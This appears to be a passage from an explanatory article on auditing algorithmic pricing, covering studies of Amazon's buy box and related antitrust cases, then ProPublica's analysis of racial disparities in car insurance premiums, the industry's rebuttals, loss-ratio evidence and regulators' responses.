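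The Markup's *When Amazon Takes the Buy Box, It Doesn't Give It Up* (2021) compared which sellers held the buy box for 1,200 popular products at two moments 12 weeks apart. The seller had changed for fewer than three in ten products. Northeastern University researchers had recorded changes for seven in ten products over six weeks in 2016. Amazon held the buy box for about 40% of the products in The Markup's study, while the next most successful seller held it for 0.5%. Where Amazon had won against competitors, it still held the buy box 12 weeks later for 98% of products. Nine in ten winners used Amazon's shipping.

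Low turnover does not prove bias, because a seller with the best offer should keep winning. Christo Wilson, one of the Northeastern researchers, suggested that automated pricing or a shift toward sellers' own brands might also be responsible. Comparing two snapshots misses any seller who lost the buy box and regained it in between, which could exaggerate the decline.

Sometimes Amazon removes the buy box, so shoppers have to click through to a list of offers. Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, tracked 17,754 products hourly for eight weeks in spring 2024, along with prices on 59,301 competing websites. They wanted to know whether Amazon was hiding poor offers, as it maintains, or punishing sellers whose products cost less elsewhere, as the US government alleges.

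The buy box was missing in 6.4% of hourly observations, usually for a few hours at a time. It normally had about a 0.08% chance of disappearing in a given hour. That chance rose by 4.8 percentage points if the winning seller left and no comparable offer remained, and by 4.3 points if the winner raised its price by 10% or more. A lower price at Walmart added only 0.22 points. The chance was 0.64 points lower when Amazon itself was selling the product. Gleason and colleagues concluded that the main triggers fit Amazon's explanation, with some support for the government's. But the Walmart effect may matter more than it seems, because a seller leaves in a single hour, while a lower price elsewhere can last for weeks and add to the risk every hour.

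Losing the buy box hurt sellers quickly. Their products dropped sharply in search results within an hour and disappeared from search ads within 12 hours. After two days, their sales rank was 12% worse. Prices on competing sites did not change noticeably in that time. The study observed Amazon in 2024, five years after the company dropped its explicit ban on sellers charging less elsewhere and six months into the government's lawsuit, so the results cannot show how Amazon behaved earlier.

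### Antitrust action

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, investigated whether the buy box favored Amazon's retail business and sellers who used its shipping. In December 2022 it made Amazon's promises to change its practices legally binding, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2022), and closed the case without a final ruling that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the buy box winner and to display a second buy box for a different offer on the same product, according to Digital Policy Alert. Sellers in the Prime program may also choose their own delivery companies. After consulting interested parties, the Commission got Amazon to make the second offer more prominent, according to a longer version of the announcement, also titled *Antitrust*. A breach could bring a fine of 10% of annual turnover, according to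 the law firm Willkie (2022), but the promises do not bind Amazon in the United States.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon on September 26, 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The FTC now lists 18 state attorneys general and Puerto Rico as its fellow plaintiffs. In its announcement of the suit, the FTC (2023) alleged that Amazon makes sellers use its costly fulfillment service, which ProPublica's story also covered, to qualify for Prime. The plaintiffs also allege that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on other sites, which ProPublica did not examine. They say that Amazon has used a mechanism since 2015 to disqualify such sellers' offers from the buy box, and that its pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

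In autumn 2024 Judge John Chun let the federal claims proceed but dismissed some claims by New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma and Maryland, Fortune (2024) reported. Chun will decide the case without a jury and will consider remedies separately from liability. The trial is due to begin in Seattle on March 29, 2027, and the two sides have until December 23, 2026 to file their replies on the last major pretrial motions. The trial could still be delayed. A California judge has called a January start for another trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether the later trials must move too.

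## Car insurance premiums compared with claims in four states

Most American car insurers base part of a driver's premium on where the car is kept, a practice called territorial rating. A driver who moves across town can therefore pay a different price for the same policy, even with the same car and driving record. Insurers say the difference reflects local risks such as heavy traffic.

Minority neighborhoods have long paid more under this system. The Consumer Federation of America found in 2015 that predominantly African-American neighborhoods paid 70% more on average than other areas. An insurers' association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". If true, this would be a good legal defense, because most states define unfair discrimination in insurance as price differences that don't reflect expected losses and expenses. ProPublica and Consumer Reports tested the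 claim in 2017 by comparing premiums in minority and white areas where insurers paid out similar amounts.

Few people had been able to compare car insurance premiums with claims in each area, because insurers treat their losses by area as trade secrets. In 1997 Birny Birnbaum, a Texas consumer advocate, used insurers' figures by ZIP code to name the "worst redliners" in the state. The insurers sued, and a judge sided with them. Twenty years later ProPublica asked every state and the District of Columbia for claims data by ZIP code, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided any.

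### How ProPublica compared the areas

The main analysis used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. She buys the same liability insurance everywhere. Liability insurance pays for injuries and damage a driver causes to others, and most states require it.

For the risk of each area, ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* used the average loss:

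$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\text{dollars insurers paid on liability claims}}{\text{number of cars insured}}$$

This figure combines data from nearly all insurers in three of the states and about 70% of the market in Texas. The reporters then fitted two curves for each company, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest, showing how its premiums changed as average loss rose. They used smoothing splines, which are curves that can bend with the data, because they did not know the shape of the insurers' formulas. Fitting straight lines led to similar conclusions.

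Finally, they averaged each curve's predictions and divided one average by the other:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average predicted premium in minority ZIP codes}}{\text{average predicted premium in other ZIP codes}}$$

A ratio of 1.2 means the teacher would pay 20% more in the minority areas. The reporters calculated the ratio only for ZIP codes with average losses above $250 per car, or $200 in Illinois, so that the two groups would have similar risk.

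| State | Definition of a minority ZIP code | Claims data | Companies charging at least 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | More than 50% minority residents | 2012–2014 | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | More than 50% minority residents | 2011–2015 | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | More than 66% minority residents | 2011–2015 | 9 of 18 |
| California | On the state's list of 145 "underserved" areas | 2007–2011 | 8 of 21 |

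ProPublica said that risk did not appear to justify the disparities at the 21 Missouri companies, and its published ratios show a disparity above 10% at each one. In Illinois the gap appeared at every level of risk. In the other three states it appeared only in the riskiest areas, where premiums rose with losses in minority neighborhoods but stayed about the same in whiter ones.

The company counts overstate how uniform the pattern was. Many of the companies share a parent group with others and charge nearly identical rates. All eight counted in California belong to Liberty Mutual, Nationwide or USAA. Two Allstate companies there charged slightly less in minority areas. In Texas, six of the nine were less than one percentage point above the 10% threshold.

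California counts a ZIP code as underserved only if it has a minority population above 66%, a below-median income and many uninsured drivers. According to *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017), which reanalyzed the data, only a third of California ZIP codes with more than 60% minority residents are underserved. ProPublica put the rest in its comparison group. The California ratios therefore describe poor minority areas and cannot support ProPublica's claim that affluent minority areas also pay more. ProPublica supported that claim with examples such as View Park, a wealthy, mostly minority part of Los Angeles, where Safeco charged 13% more than in a white suburb with comparable risk.

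### Two neighborhoods in Chicago

ProPublica's story compared two Geico customers. Otis Nash, a security guard, lived in East Garfield Park, a poor and mostly minority neighborhood. Ryan Hedges, an advertising executive, lived in Lake View, which is richer and largely white. Their actual bills are hard to compare because they had different ages, cars and coverage, so the quotes for the teacher are more useful:

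| | East Garfield Park | Lake View |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per car | $172 | $216 |
| Geico's quote for the teacher | $409 | $338 |
| Premium per dollar of average loss | $2.38 | $1.56 |

Insurers paid out 20% less per car in East Garfield Park, but Geico charged the teacher 21% more there. The premium was about 52% higher per dollar of losses.

ProPublica also reported that Geico's base rate for property damage in Nash's area, $753, was eight times what insurers paid out per car on such claims. That comparison is misleading because insurers adjust the base rate for each driver. The teacher's whole liability premium, including injury coverage, was $409.

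A 1972 Illinois law requires each insurer to charge one rate for bodily injury throughout Chicago, but property damage rates can vary. Eight companies charged over 10% more in the city's minority areas than in its non-minority areas with similar risk, and far more companies did so statewide. State Farm's main company had a ratio of 1.19 across Illinois but 0.995 in Chicago. ProPublica found that many insurers charged high premiums throughout the city, whatever the neighborhood's risk. Chicago has a third of the state's minority ZIP codes, so part of the statewide disparity is a difference between Chicago and the rest of Illinois.

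### The actuary's objection

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, responded in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*. He argued that ProPublica had compared one driver's premium with the losses of everyone in her ZIP code.

In his example, drivers cost insurers $200 if they drive 10,000 miles a year and $100 if they drive 5,000. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that charges a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places is being fair. But because average losses are $200 in the first ZIP code and $100 in the minority one, the premium in the minority ZIP code looks twice as high relative to risk. The calculation for Nash's and Hedges's neighborhoods has the same weakness.

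In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the two organizations replied that they had compared minority areas with other areas that had similar accident costs. They had, but the objection still applies if Lynch's example is changed slightly. Suppose the minority area has more dangerous roads, where each 1,000 miles costs $30 in claims, and its residents drive 5,000 miles a year. The white area's roads cost $15 per 1,000 miles, and its residents drive 10,000 miles. Average losses are $150 in both areas. A fair insurer would charge a 10,000-mile driver $300 in the minority area and $150 in the white one, and ProPublica's method would give a ratio of 2.

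The problem can be written more generally. Let *g* be the risk of driving in an area and *m* the average cost of its residents as drivers, so that the average loss is *gm*. If *d* is the fixed driver's own risk, her fair premium is *gd*, ignoring expenses. For a minority area M and a white area W with equal average losses,

$$\frac{\text{fair premium in M}}{\text{fair premium in W}} = \frac{g_M d}{g_W d} = \frac{g_M}{g_W} = \frac{m_W}{m_M}$$

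Because the fixed driver's risk, *d*, cancels out, ProPublica does not answer Lynch by adding that it repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles. The 44 profiles show that the result was not peculiar to a teacher with a Camry. But each profile stayed the same from one area to the next while the residents changed, so all 44 could have the same bias.

The equation also shows that fair prices could produce a ratio of 1.3 only if drivers from the minority area would cost insurers about 23% less than drivers from the white area when both drove in the same place. Lynch offered no evidence of such a difference, and some later figures from Missouri suggest the opposite. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) found that insurers classed 38% of drivers as higher risk in areas where minorities were over 80% of residents, compared with 25% in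 areas where minorities were under 20%. If those drivers really were riskier, ProPublica's method would have understated the disparity.

The institute also hired Pinnacle Actuarial Resources, a consulting firm, to review the study, and ProPublica gave the firm its data and code. Lynch said Pinnacle agreed with him. The Insurance Information Institute's *Drivers Benefit From a Competitive Auto Insurance Market* (2021) quoted the firm as having "multiple concerns with the analysis and resulting conclusions", but the quotation does not identify a further error.

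### Coverage limits and unreliable averages

Lynch's remark about policy limits may be a stronger objection than his mileage example. The teacher's policy covers up to $100,000 per injured person wherever she lives, but real drivers choose different limits. If a driver with a $25,000 limit causes an $80,000 injury, the insurer pays $25,000, whereas it would pay the full $80,000 under the teacher's policy. An area where people buy little coverage can therefore have low average losses even if its roads are dangerous.

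California's data avoid this problem because the state caps losses at the minimum coverage. ProPublica could not get capped losses for Illinois, Missouri or Texas, and did not mention the issue in its reply to Lynch. If people in minority areas bought less coverage, which is plausible where incomes are lower, some of the disparity in those three states is an artifact of the uncapped data. California did have the smallest share of companies above 10%, but it also regulates insurers more strictly and requires them to give location less weight than driving record.

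The average losses may also be unreliable. R-squared, the share of variation in premiums that a curve accounts for, was no higher than 0.14 for any company in minority areas of Illinois, and it was close to zero for many companies in Chicago. In California's underserved areas, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.88. ProPublica warned that low values made its averages less precise, but it found similar results when it checked them against medians and actual premiums. It also took the low values as a sign that insurers' prices had little to do with risk.

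Another explanation is that a few years of claims are a poor measure of risk in places with few cars. One serious crash can make a quiet rural ZIP code look dangerous, and an insurer with more data would be right not to raise its prices much. Many of the white areas with high recorded losses may have been places like this, while minority areas with the same losses were dangerous year after year. In that case, the areas with the highest recorded losses would show a disparity even if prices were fair. California adjusts its figures for small populations, which may partly explain why premiums fit losses better there.

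These problems remain in recent work with the Illinois data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that premiums averaged $482 in majority-minority ZIP codes and $356 in the others. Premiums were therefore 35.5% higher in majority-minority ZIP codes, while losses were 11.6% higher, so premiums were about 21% higher relative to losses. The data set has 31,382 observations, but these are 34 companies' quotes for the same 923 ZIP codes, of which only 104 are majority-minority. Any error in the loss figure for one of those ZIP codes affects the results for every company.

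### Nationwide's own losses

Insurers and California's regulator also objected that one company's losses can differ from the industry average. ProPublica could check this in one case because Nationwide had included its internal losses in a 2015 California filing. Using the state's figures, the reporters had found that Nationwide's Allied subsidiary charged 14% more in risky underserved areas. The disparity rose to 21% when they used Nationwide's figures.

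This is good evidence that industry averages did not create the disparity at Allied. But it covers one insurer in one state, and the correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's was only 0.43, so industry averages can be an imprecise measure of a single company's risk. The check also does not answer Lynch's main objection, since Nationwide's losses too depend on the mix of customers, which varies by area.

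### What loss ratios show

Regulators and the industry prefer to compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A low ratio suggests that customers are paying a lot relative to their risk. This test avoids the problems caused by differences in drivers and coverage limits because the premiums and claims come from the same policies.

In Missouri, the liability loss ratio rose from 62.5% in areas with under 20% minority residents to 70.1% in areas with over 80%. The Missouri Department of Insurance concluded that minority areas were not overcharged and that ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong". Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, presented similar figures from an insurers' association:

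| Area | Minority neighborhoods | Other neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with overcharges of 20% or 30% for the average driver in a minority area, but they do not rule out smaller ones. Part of every premium covers office costs that are much the same for each policy, so loss ratios tend to be higher where premiums are higher, even if the insurer's margin in dollars is the same. In Missouri's cheapest tenth of territories, about $126 of the average $245 premium was left after claims. In the most expensive tenth, about $136 of $399 was left, so the higher loss ratio there did not mean a lower margin.

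The Illinois figures also fit ProPublica's finding that premiums were high throughout Chicago. Loss ratios were lower in the city than in the rest of the state, for both minority and other neighborhoods. Drivers in Chicago's minority neighborhoods paid about 6% more per dollar of claims than drivers in other neighborhoods outside Chicago. Lynch's comparison leaves out that difference because it separates the city from the rest of the state.

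Differences between companies can be lost in industry-wide loss ratios, and averages for all drivers are a poor guide to pricing for a careful driver with excellent credit. Such a driver in a minority area could be overcharged while her neighbors were undercharged.

*Matching Rate to Risk* (Klein 2021), a paper commissioned by a trade association, found that loss ratios tended to be higher in poorer areas nationally, though not in every state. It did not test race directly. Klein had earlier told ProPublica that when he studied redlining in the 1990s for the national association of insurance regulators, the regulators' association sided with the industry against collecting the loss data he needed.

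### California's rate adjustments

When the story came out, California's Department of Insurance said that "the study's flawed methodology results in a flawed conclusion". It then based a new way of reviewing rates on ProPublica's method, and in September 2017 it required Nationwide and USAA to change their rates, according to ProPublica's follow-up story, *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, reposted by Consumer Watchdog.

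The errors concerned a rule for areas with too few claims to estimate risk reliably. Insurers must first combine their own data with the state's. If that is not enough, they may group neighboring ZIP codes and assign them one risk level. Suppose a rural ZIP code has average losses of $300 and the insurer groups it with three neighbors of the same size whose losses are $180. The group's average is $210, so drivers in the riskiest ZIP code pay as if their losses were $90 lower. A city ZIP code with $300 losses and plenty of claims gets no reduction. Because California's sparsely populated areas tend to be whiter, the rule can create a racial gap in premiums even if insurers don't use race to set them.

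Grouping can also explain why the gap appeared only in risky areas. Averaging lowers prices only where losses are above the group's average, and the three neighbors pay more than their own losses would suggest. Averaging is reasonable when the $300 figure reflects only bad luck, but it also lets insurers choose which areas to combine. Ken Allen, a deputy commissioner, said the companies had made "some subjective determinations". Nationwide had made what he called a "procedural error", and USAA had not applied updated industry figures where its own data were insufficient.

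The department expected the changes to largely erase the disparities at both companies. Allen could not say how the changes would affect customers' bills, partly because they coincided with an overall rate increase. Nationwide denied that its changes were connected to ProPublica's findings, although its filing included quotes for a "ProPublica risk example". USAA said it had finished months of calculations before the updated figures appeared, and that the department had approved its earlier filing. Liberty Mutual, which had the largest disparity in California, was still under investigation.

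A department spokeswoman nevertheless said staff had found no sign that the analysis "revealed valid legal issues". The department did not review past rates or order refunds. Consumers Union's *California Department of Insurance Review of Class Plan Filings for Disparate Pricing* (2017) asked the department to check whether drivers had overpaid and, if so, to compensate them.

The adjustments are the best confirmation of ProPublica's work, because regulators who could see the companies' calculations found faults at two of the three groups it had flagged in California. However, they do not validate every ratio. Lynch later quoted a California analysis of two unnamed insurers that used a "corrected model". Each insurer charged 25% more in underserved areas, but losses there were 40% higher for one and 27% higher for the other, so neither was overcharging by that measure.

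### Later tests and rules

In November 2024, the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking published *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, which examined real policies instead of quotes for an imaginary driver. Insurers do not record race, so the department's consultants inferred it from names and addresses. Washington, D.C. bans territorial rating, but Black drivers still paid an average of $1,031 a year, compared with $705 for white drivers. Accounting for driving record, age, coverage limits and other factors reduced the difference from $326 to $271. The department suspected that credit scores and homeownership discounts contributed to the difference, but it had no data on them.

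The department could match premiums to claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% |
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% |

Black drivers' premiums were 1.44 times white drivers', but their losses were 2.38 times as high. Insurers had about $413 left per policy after paying Black drivers' claims and $453 after paying white drivers', so fixed office costs cannot explain Black drivers' higher loss ratio. These figures count against the idea that Black drivers as a group pay too much for their risk, but they do not show that a Black driver and a white driver with the same risk pay the same. The department said it had no evidence that Black drivers drove more dangerously, and it proposed a test weighing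 how well a rating factor predicts losses against how closely it correlates with race.

Michigan banned the use of ZIP codes in setting car insurance prices, but insurers could still define territories in other ways and continued to price by territory, according to The Markup's *Michigan's fair and reasonable reforms allowed car insurers to charge more* (2024). A 2021 Colorado law aims to prevent unfair discrimination resulting from insurers' use of outside data and predictive models. AIR (2023) called the law the main reason for a new market in fairness testing, in which Pinnacle was among the firms advising insurers.

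In November 2026 Missouri proposed requiring insurers to justify all car insurance rates actuarially by 2028 (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). The proposal would also ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in a crash. Drivers in minority areas could still pay more wherever insurers showed that losses were higher, because the rule is not about race.
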